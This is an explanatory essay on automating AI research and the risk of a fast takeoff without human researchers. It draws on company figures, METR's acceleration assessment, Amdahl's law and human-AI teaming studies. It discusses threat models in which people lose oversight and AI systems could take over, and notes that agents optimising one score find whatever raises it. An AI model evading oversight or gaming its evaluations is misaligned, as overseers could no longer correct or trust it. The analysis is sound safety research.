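# The risks of a fast AI takeoff without human researchers, and what would remain for people

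## What a fast takeoff without human researchers means

A fast takeoff is a period in which artificial intelligence (AI) advances as much within months or less as it would have in years at the earlier pace. People usually expect it to come from AI research itself, through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and develop better successors, which then do the same. A fast takeoff that happens this way is called an intelligence explosion. Recursive self-improvement is "full" when it needs no human work.

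The companies that make the leading AI systems already use those systems to do a growing share of their research. If the systems did all of it, the research might move faster than human researchers could follow and leave them with nothing to add. Experts disagree about whether this will happen, and their disagreement is hard to judge without some idea of what AI research involves and what role people play in it.

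### Where people enter the making of a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It gets its abilities from training rather than from instructions written by developers. Developers build a neural network, a large web of simple connected units, and give it examples. When the network gets something wrong, a training program slightly adjusts the strength of its connections. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes the product as "grown more than designed".

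The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides AI development into stages. Developers and data workers collect text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and harmful content. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples from this data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then prepares the model for use. People write examples for it to imitate, or reward the outputs they prefer and penalise others. In mathematics and programming, software can check the answers and assign the rewards without a person. Developers next add other components, such as a chat window, web access and filters, and release the system or use it inside the company. They keep correcting it after that, based on what happens in use.

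Preparing data and post-training take the most human labour, though artificially generated data is reducing the amount needed. Pre-training mostly requires compute, the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems and to test ideas.

Those stages describe how one model is made. AI research and development (AI R&D) is broader and includes all the work of improving AI systems, from choosing ideas and writing code to running experiments and training models. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark for Anthropic, divides this work into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the machines and monitor training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, gives a more detailed breakdown, with more than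 sixty tasks under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Epoch AI warns that future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like today's human workflow, which a list of human tasks would not capture.

The highest-level decisions in the research process commit a whole company. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people there still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Making these choices well requires research taste, which is judgement about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust.

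People also do two safety jobs, alignment and oversight. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers and users intend. Pachocki sees generalisation as the difficulty, because a model learns good conduct in the situations that training covers and then has to apply it in situations that nobody foresaw. Oversight is people's ability to see, judge and correct what AI systems do, and it matters most where alignment has failed.

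AI can improve because developers get more and better chips, or because they get more out of the chips they have. The second kind of improvement is called software progress, and it comes from better algorithms, data and methods. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on software because a company can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually takes years because it needs new factories and data centres.

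### Good's argument

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good published the argument that most later writing on the subject starts from. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". Good concluded that the machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quotes both the argument and this conclusion in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993).

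Good's premises imply a machine that is better at design than people, but I don't think they imply an intelligence explosion.

For the loop to speed up, each generation must also find its next improvement without too much extra difficulty, and Good gives no reason in the passage to expect that. A machine could be the best designer on Earth and still gain less from each redesign than from the one before. Good also doesn't say there how long a generation takes to build and test.

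The loop needs only a machine that is skilled at making AI, whereas Good's machine had to beat people at everything. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", called such a starting point a "seed AI". Once AI systems could write code and run experiments, the companies that build them began to treat the loop as an engineering goal. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

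Salvaggio doubts that AI will be able to keep improving itself without people. To do so, a system needs a way to determine which changes are improvements. In programming and mathematics a program can check the answer, and training against such checks accounts for much of the recent gain in those fields. But a system that is good at checkable tasks may still lack other abilities that research requires, such as recognising that an approach has failed and starting again. If it learns only from its own output, it may then amplify its own errors, like the feedback from a microphone too close to its loudspeaker. This is a serious objection to the idea that AI can do without people, but it applies much less to how fast AI could improve if a few people supplied the missing judgement.

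### Speed and human contribution

How fast AI improves is a separate question from whether people still contribute to the improvement. Their contribution can be measured by how much worse or slower AI research would go without them. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, uses this test on the blog Planned Obsolescence and illustrates it with farming. Cotra estimates that yields would probably fall by well over 90% without modern machinery, and by 100% without people, because the tractors would sit idle. By this measure, the human contribution to farming is as large as it was a thousand years ago, even though farming has become vastly more productive.

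Machines could also run a field by themselves and still advance it slowly. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop where AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts kept misunderstanding one another because they pictured automation differently. The table below shows four of the ways they pictured it.

| | People still contribute | People no longer contribute |
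|---|---|---|
| Progress speeds up sharply | "Expanding pie": AI takes over tasks, but further progress keeps calling for new kinds of human work | "Explosion": AI takes over all the work, and each gain speeds up the next |
| Progress stays moderate or fades | "Amdahl's law": the tasks that AI cannot do hold back the rest | "Fizzle": AI takes over the work, but the gains are too small to compound |

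Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, describes how the parts of a process that aren't sped up increasingly limit its overall speed. If AI did nine-tenths of AI research instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their old speed, research as a whole would run ten times faster. If people did only a hundredth, it could run a hundred times faster. A human bottleneck therefore caps the speed-up, but the cap can be very high. The border between the two left-hand cells depends on how much work stays with people.

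Popular accounts tend to leave out the "fizzle", in which progress fades even after full automation, the point at which AI systems can do every task in AI R&D without human work. In Chan and colleagues' model, this happens if new ideas become harder to find faster than the automated workforce grows. An explosion could also begin before full automation, since, as Epoch AI notes, AI systems would probably speed research up a good deal before they could do all of it. The table's columns and rows are therefore the ends of two scales.

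The distinction matters because each scale carries different dangers. A fast takeoff without human researchers combines the two sources of added risk that Toner and colleagues identify. First, people who do less of the research understand less of it and have fewer chances to catch a fault. Second, faster progress gives everyone, from company staff to legislators, less time to notice a new capability and respond.

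Anthropic reported that Claude, its AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026. That figure doesn't measure how much faster the research went, or how badly it would have gone without the human staff. People's contribution to research is also separate from their authority over it. A board that must approve each new model may slow research down, which makes its contribution negative on Cotra's test, and still have the most important human role at the company.

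### Anthropic's three futures

In one of the three scenarios Anthropic describes, the trend stalls. Curves that look exponential may turn out to be S-shaped, more compute and data may not produce the judgement of a great researcher, or chips and electricity may run short. Even then, Anthropic expects large changes, because society has barely absorbed existing models. It thinks a stall is unlikely because no capability it can measure has yet departed from its trend. This is weak evidence, since an S-curve looks much like an exponential until it starts to bend.

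Anthropic thinks AI development is more likely to become largely automated while people continue to choose research directions and judge results. A firm of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic already sees the bottlenecks expected from Amdahl's law. Its AI systems produce code faster than people can review it, and its staff have more new ideas and projects than they can pursue.

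In a fast takeoff without human researchers, AI systems would build their successors. The pace would depend on compute and how quickly the systems find efficiencies. People would mostly shift to overseeing and verifying the work of what Anthropic calls an expanding "virtual lab". Anthropic is least certain about alignment in this scenario. Well-aligned systems might find solutions that human researchers have missed, or be wise enough to stop. Alternatively, the rare faults in today's models might pass from each generation to the next, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control. Daily life could still change more slowly than AI research, because greater intelligence can't immediately show what a drug does over decades or make an election happen sooner.

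In the table, a stall belongs in the lower left cell, human direction with compounding gains in the upper left, and self-building AI in the upper right. Anthropic does not list the "fizzle" separately, but its remark that compute would set the pace allows for one. The company bases its ranking of the three futures largely on internal data about products it sells. However, it says in the same essay that slowing development to gain time would probably be good if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

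### The September 2026 paper

The paper by Chan and colleagues followed three months later, with 22 authors. Alan Chan works at GovAI, a research institute for AI governance. The other authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, who all hold the Turing Award, computing's highest honour; Pachocki of OpenAI, Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; the philosopher Hilary Greaves; and the economist Anton Korinek, who is also affiliated with Anthropic. Their involvement makes it hard to dismiss the subject as the worry of outsiders, but the paper is not independent of the companies. Clark also co-wrote Anthropic's essay, and much of the paper's evidence on automation consists of figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published about themselves.

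The paper argues that AI systems are on track to automate most AI R&D within a few years, and possibly all of it, and that this could set off an intelligence explosion through software progress alone. It describes the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed, and concludes that productivity gains so far have not reached the necessary threshold. It identifies three ways this could cause harm: capabilities could grow faster than society can steer them or adapt, people could lose oversight and control of AI systems, and the checks that keep any one state, company or branch of government from dominating the others could erode.

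They want governments to prepare in advance, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than policymaking normally does, but they also give reasons why the damage might be smaller. AI systems could surpass people in narrow fields such as mathematics long before they do in general, which would leave more time to respond. Experiments, supply chains and regulation could slow new technology even after AI had become superhuman. The same automated researchers could also work on safety.

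## How much of AI research is already automated

Most of the evidence on automation comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which measure their own staff at work. The evidence is strongest for writing code and weaker the closer the work is to deciding what to study. A program can count lines of code or time an experiment, but there is no agreed way to score the choice of a research problem.

### Writing code

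Anthropic's figure of more than 80% for May 2026 is Claude's share of merged lines, the lines of code that staff add to the company's shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of Claude Code, its coding agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, running programs and correcting its work as it goes). Anthropic's leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. The lower figure is cautious because the company's tracking misses some of the lines Claude wrote, and the remaining lines include files generated by other software.

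Anthropic counts the code each engineer merges per day as a measure of output. The number stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, and by the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level for a typical engineer. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the extra code is also work that staff would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years, but nobody would have spent that long on it, so the estimate does not represent time Anthropic saved.

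Code quality is harder to establish. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though some disagree. A reviewer built on Claude now checks every proposed change before it is merged. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Some of the best engineers in the field had missed those bugs.

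How much help Claude needs is a better measure of automation than how much code it writes. Anthropic sorts coding sessions by difficulty, and a separate copy of Claude judges whether each one succeeded without corrections. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer doesn't know what the answer will look like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. One such session began after a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. A person would normally have needed two or three days.

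The model used as the judge for these figures belongs to the same family as the system it judges, and staff may give that system different work as they come to trust it. The trend is therefore more informative than the level. By the company's count, the share of work done with only high-level supervision also rose, from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. People were still more closely involved in about three-quarters of the work.

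### Running experiments

Experiments are easiest to automate when someone has fixed the goal and a program can score the result. Anthropic runs a test of this kind on every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

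The possible gain depends on how wasteful the starting code is, so the result doesn't mean that real training would run 52 times faster, and Anthropic warns against reading it that way. But on the same task, Claude went in eleven months from slightly below what a skilled person achieves in a working day to far above it.

In June 2026, the total running time of AI agents at OpenAI overtook the total working time of people. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, which may produce much more or much less than a person would in eight hours. For example, a researcher can set four agents to work on one problem and discard three of the answers. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile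 used more than $7,000 worth. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any earlier month since tracking began in January 2025. The company's compute also grew a lot over that period, so agents explain only part of the rise. A smaller sign of change is that several teams that held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken saw attendance fall during 2026, and one stopped holding the sessions.

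People still have to step in often. OpenAI found that, over the six months to July, more than half of agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An AI system estimated how long each task would take a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. The sample leaves out tasks whose outcome the system couldn't determine, and judgement may well matter most in those.

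These results fit OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system saves a great deal of labour, but if it regularly needs help to finish a day's work, it would fail at many of the tasks it now completes if no person were there to help.

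Anthropic went further in April 2026 and left a series of experiments to a group of Claude agents. The agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Researchers call this weak-to-strong supervision, and they measure how much of the gap a method closes between the weak supervisor's own score and the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If those scores were 60% and 80%, a method that brought the strong model to 70% would have closed half of the gap.

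Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. They recovered 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment.

The result did not transfer cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic uses in production. This is a serious shortcoming because a method for supervising strong models has to work on strong models. The problem may be typical of this kind of automation, since agents that can test many ideas against one score tend to find whatever raises that score. A person still has to check whether the finding holds elsewhere.

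### Choosing the next step

Much of a researcher's judgement goes into small decisions about what to try next. Anthropic tested how well Claude makes these decisions, using real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. Several Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

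The researcher had made a poor choice in every one of those moments, so the models were being compared with weak human decisions. To check the judge, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time.

If a researcher's decisions were evenly split between the two kinds, a model with scores of 64% and 20% would win about 42% of the time. The actual figure depends on the real split, which is unknown. The better the researcher, the less useful the model's advice. The model would also have to recognise which kind of decision it was facing, and this test doesn't measure that. No one carried out the models' proposals, so the judge could see the consequences of the researcher's step but had to imagine those of the model's.

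In a separate test, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found a similar mixture of strength and poor judgement in an early version of Mythos Preview. The model was given an unpublished machine-learning task and rediscovered four of the five key insights, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 found two. METR estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to think of those insights, implement them and test them. But the model was poor at telling good ideas from bad ones, tested its hypotheses too little and drew conclusions too confidently.

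By October 2026 a newer model was beating experts at part of this work. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) tried to separate judgement from coding skill. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent always ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, which roughly means it got as far with less than half the compute. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

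TasteVal is stronger evidence of research taste than Anthropic's next-step test, because the model had to continue from the results of its own choices and was compared with humans at their best rather than at their worst. Saving compute is also a sensible goal, since experiments inside a company compete for the same chips. But TasteVal has only eight tasks, and the experts worked on assigned problems, which may not be where a scientist's taste matters most. They were also newly recruited, so they lacked knowledge that a researcher gains from spending years on one question.

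### Choosing the problem

AI work has fared worse when judged as finished research. In "shadow evaluations", AI systems attempted the research behind papers that hadn't come out yet, and the papers' authors rejected the AI versions.

This result is compatible with TasteVal. An AI system can reach a measurable goal cheaply and still write a poor paper, because a paper also has to persuade experts that its evidence supports its claims and that the claims are worth making. Authors aren't neutral judges of a rival to their own work, so they may have been too harsh, but they are also unusually well placed to notice when an argument only looks sound. Even in a shadow evaluation, people still supply the research problem.

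There is much less evidence on whether AI can find a problem worth studying. OpenAI used Epoch AI's list of research tasks to sort the text and code that its coding agents produced between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs have since grown notably. Every category grew, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the output in August.

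That fraction probably understates how much agents influence plans, because a decision about what to study may take only a paragraph even when it leads to thousands of lines of code. The count also doesn't distinguish work that agents can't do from work that researchers prefer to do themselves. Still, it suggests that OpenAI's staff were not yet delegating much of the planning, even as they delegated more of almost everything else.

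### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Speeding up individual tasks does not necessarily make the models improve faster. An experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still wait weeks for computing time, and ten quick experiments may all fail. Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data, and METR published its estimate of the overall pace on 5 November 2026.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made the estimate. The work lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks for comparing models), training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. METR did not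 test the unreleased models or ask to, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025, and the results depend a good deal on the method of analysis.

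| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using unpublished evidence as well | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

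A pace of 1.9 means that Anthropic made roughly two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year. The confidence interval understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on assumptions about how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. From the published benchmarks alone, a reader could reasonably believe that the pace of progress had barely increased or that it had nearly tripled.

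METR gives two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Slow progress before late 2025 could also exaggerate the later rise, because a company catching up looks much like one whose research has sped up.

Newer, unreleased models make it much harder to argue that AI progress made a single jump rather than a lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could suggest one leap, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise the old rate of progress. The unreleased models also raised the estimated speed-up to about 1.9 times, from about 1.7 in documentation that Anthropic had published with an earlier model. Many people who follow the subject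 closely had expected less. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, then without AI's contribution Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

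The guess is subjective, and Anthropic's staff have no consensus on it. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments when each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Each could be right about their own part of the company.

AI appears to have achieved this speed-up mainly by helping people rather than replacing them. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". Progress can therefore double well before full automation. Epoch AI had raised this as one possibility in advance, and METR's assessment is the best evidence so far that it has happened.

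### The evidence that Anthropic withheld

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because, according to its opening notice, Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and they affect some of the most important findings. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks.

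Anthropic said it made the redactions because the details could help other AI developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic's reason is plausible, because if the evidence includes methods that speed up research, publishing it would spread them. But Anthropic also benefits from the secrecy, and it chose what to redact.

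Drawing on METR's work, Brinsa compares Anthropic's public risk report from August with a fuller version that METR read in private. The public report described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which a reader could have taken to mean 1.2 or 1.5. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

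METR's independence from Anthropic was limited. Anthropic had no control over METR's methods or conclusions, but Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between improving capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

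*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development while METR was at work. Investors might welcome proof of rapid progress, but regulators might not, so it is hard to say how these pressures would affect what the company chose to disclose.

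### What the measures miss

Anthropic staff report a far larger speed-up than the models' scores suggest. In March 2026 the company polled 130 employees across its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. In informal polls on the company's chat system in October, the average answer for the strongest internal model was about twelve times. METR treated the October polls as very loose evidence.

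There are good reasons to distrust such answers. Anthropic expected the true gain in March to be somewhat lower than fourfold, and cited METR's finding that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes the claim literally, to mean that employees did everything four times as fast, including thinking, writing and sitting in meetings. It describes this as very unlikely, and estimates that it would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey in it gave little evidence about the level of risk, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way they were framed.

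But the figures of twelve and two are compatible, because people can work twelve times as fast without the company's models improving at the same rate, which also depends on other things. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers may have to work about ten times as fast for progress to double. METR's result therefore makes the October polls somewhat more credible.

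Nearly all the evidence in this field is hard to interpret, as METR (2026) explains in a July note on measurement. Lines of code, agent-hours and impressive projects are inputs to research that are hard to compare with human effort, and companies are more likely to report successes than failures. For example, readers don't know how many projects comparable to the weak-to-strong one failed. Measuring the output of research, which is better models, avoids that problem but shows progress late. Scores can rise only after a model has the new capability, and by then the company may have been using it internally for weeks or months.

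Benchmarks are also becoming too easy to measure the newest models well. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half of the time. According to Anthropic, this rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. For Mythos Preview, METR could say only that it was at least sixteen hours, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research had become harder to measure as they improved. Once a model gets almost everything right, even a large improvement barely raises its score, so faster progress could look like a slowdown.

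AI improves most easily at well-specified tasks, so an index built from them could start rising twice as fast while AI's ability to choose good problems improved slowly or not at all. METR is uncertain how its benchmark results relate to broader real-world ability, and its assessment covers only one company.

The largest gap in this evidence is a measure of what human researchers contribute. METR estimated how much slower Anthropic's progress would be without AI, but Cotra's test depends on how much slower it would be without people. To measure that, a company would have to let its agents choose the problems, run the work and judge the results for some time without its researchers intervening. The agents in the weak-to-strong project came closest to those conditions, but people gave them the problem and the scoring system.

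## When a human researcher stops adding value

Human work may be a small part of a research project and still determine how long the project takes. The faster AI gets, the more a company gains by doing without that work, even if the people are still good at it.

### The last human step

Amdahl's law shows how large that gain is. If people keep a share h of the work at their old speed, and AI does the rest s times faster, the whole process speeds up by

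S = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If people keep five days' worth of decisions and checks in a project that used to take 100 days, h is 5%. If AI does the other 95 days' worth of work 50 times faster, that part takes 1.9 days and the whole project takes 6.9 days, making it about 14 times faster. Even with infinitely fast AI, the project would take five days, so the speed-up can never exceed a factor of 20.

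| Share of work left to people | AI does the rest 50 times faster | AI does the rest 1,000 times faster | AI does the rest instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 times | 10 times | 10 times |
| 5% | 14 times | 20 times | 20 times |
| 1% | 34 times | 91 times | 100 times |
| None | 50 times | 1,000 times | No limit |

In the 6.9-day project, human work takes up nearly three-quarters of the time. Doubling the AI's speed would save less than a day, while halving the human work would save about two and a half days. If AI took over the human work too, the project would last two days. With AI 1,000 times faster, the same project would take about five days with people and less than two and a half hours without them.

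The formula assumes that all other work waits for the human step. In practice, agents could continue with other experiments while they wait, and people could decide faster with AI's help. But faster research may also create more decisions. Some of the work people hand over will also be hard to speed up, because an experiment takes time to run on the chips no matter how quickly an AI system plans it.

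When the human share of the work is small, a few people may be able to do all of it. Most of their colleagues would then have nothing to add long before that share reached zero.

### When a check is worth the wait

Amdahl's law measures speed and ignores mistakes, which are the main reason to keep a person in the process. Suppose an AI system has changed some training code and other AI systems have reviewed the change. A further check by a person pays for itself if

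p × L > C

Here p is the chance that the person catches an error the AI reviewers missed, L is the loss avoided by catching it, and C is the cost of the delay, including the reviewer's time.

In an example with invented figures, a person catches such an error once in 200 reviews, and each error would waste $2 million of compute. Each review saves $10,000 on average, so it is worth doing if the delay costs $5,000. A few model generations later, the person catches an error only once in 2,000 reviews, so each review saves $1,000 on average. Research also moves five times as fast, so the same delay costs $25,000 and the review is no longer worth doing.

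Better models lower p because AI reviewers miss less and people understand less of what they read. They raise C because more work is waiting. Their effect on L is harder to predict. Agents might repair an ordinary bug within minutes, but a mistake in a more powerful system could do far more damage. Human reviewers also sometimes reject good changes, which adds to C.

Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on old bugs that people had missed and measured how many it would have caught. To apply the rule above, a company needs to know how often people catch what AI misses, and Anthropic's essay doesn't give that figure.

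A worse reviewer than the AI on average may still be useful if the two make different mistakes. According to Clark's *Automating AI Research* (2026), developers increasingly use AI to write code, write the tests for it, and check it. If closely related models do all three, they may share a blind spot. Toner and colleagues report that AI companies also use language models on a massive scale to filter training data and grade answers, so the same blind spot could affect the next model.

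This is why a check can be worth keeping for safety after it stops helping productivity. Suppose each check has a 1 in 100,000 chance of catching a hidden fault that would otherwise cause a $10 billion disaster. That chance alone makes the check worth $100,000, four times the cost of the delay. But if the company would bear only a tenth of the loss, the check is worth just $10,000 to the company, which then has a financial reason to drop it. Its records would probably support that decision, since they are unlikely to include such a rare disaster before the check is dropped.

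In a February 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Cotra said that people hold progress back if they check everything, but give AI systems the power to take over if they stop checking. A company could compromise by reviewing every high-stakes decision and a random sample of the rest, but it would need a reliable way to recognise the high-stakes decisions in advance. If it used AI for this, people would have to check the AI's sorting too.

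### Do people and AI together beat AI alone?

People who expect a lasting human role often assume that a person working with AI will always do better than AI alone. Chess once seemed to support this. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, introduced a form of chess in which both players could consult a computer. He drew his match against Veselin Topalov 3–3, although he had earlier beaten him 4–0 without computers. *Chess AI Implications Other Fields* recounts a 2005 tournament, open to any mixture of people and machines, in which two amateurs with three computers beat teams of grandmasters. The amateurs were rated 1685 and 1398, far below grandmaster level. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good method could beat a strong computer playing alone.

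*Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared how the same chess players did in ordinary tournaments, in tournaments where they played alongside a chess program, and in tournaments between programs. Skill at working with a program was unrelated, or even negatively related, to ordinary chess skill. If AI research is similar, the best scientists may not be the best at working with AI.

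As chess engines improved, the advantage of adding a human player disappeared. Cotra writes on Planned Obsolescence that computers alone would now easily beat human-computer teams, at least if the aim is to win as many games as possible for a given budget. A team can still draw if its human member accepts every move the engine suggests, but Cotra calls that person "pure deadweight".

Chess shows that a human-AI team's advantage over AI alone can be temporary, but it is a poor guide to how long that advantage would last in research. Chess has fixed rules and every game has a clear result, so developers could always tell whether an engine had improved.

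*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers a wider range of tasks. It combines the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured how well people did alone, how well AI did alone, and how well they did together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, conventionally a small effect.

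The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than AI, adding AI improved their results by 0.46 standard deviations, but when AI was better, adding people made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than AI alone.

One of the experiments shows both results. When people had to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time, AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When they had to identify birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task know when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule good advice and accept bad advice. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

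These findings count against a common arrangement in which AI gives advice and a person makes the final decision. More than 95% of the systems in the analysis worked that way. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their combined result was positive, but they were too few to rule out chance.

Most of the tasks involved choosing from a fixed set of options, which is a small part of research. Teams did better on tasks that involved creating something than on decisions, although their gain over the better partner on the creation tasks alone wasn't statistically significant. The analysis left out tasks that neither people nor AI could do alone, where a partnership may matter most. The experiments also predate the agents that AI companies now use.

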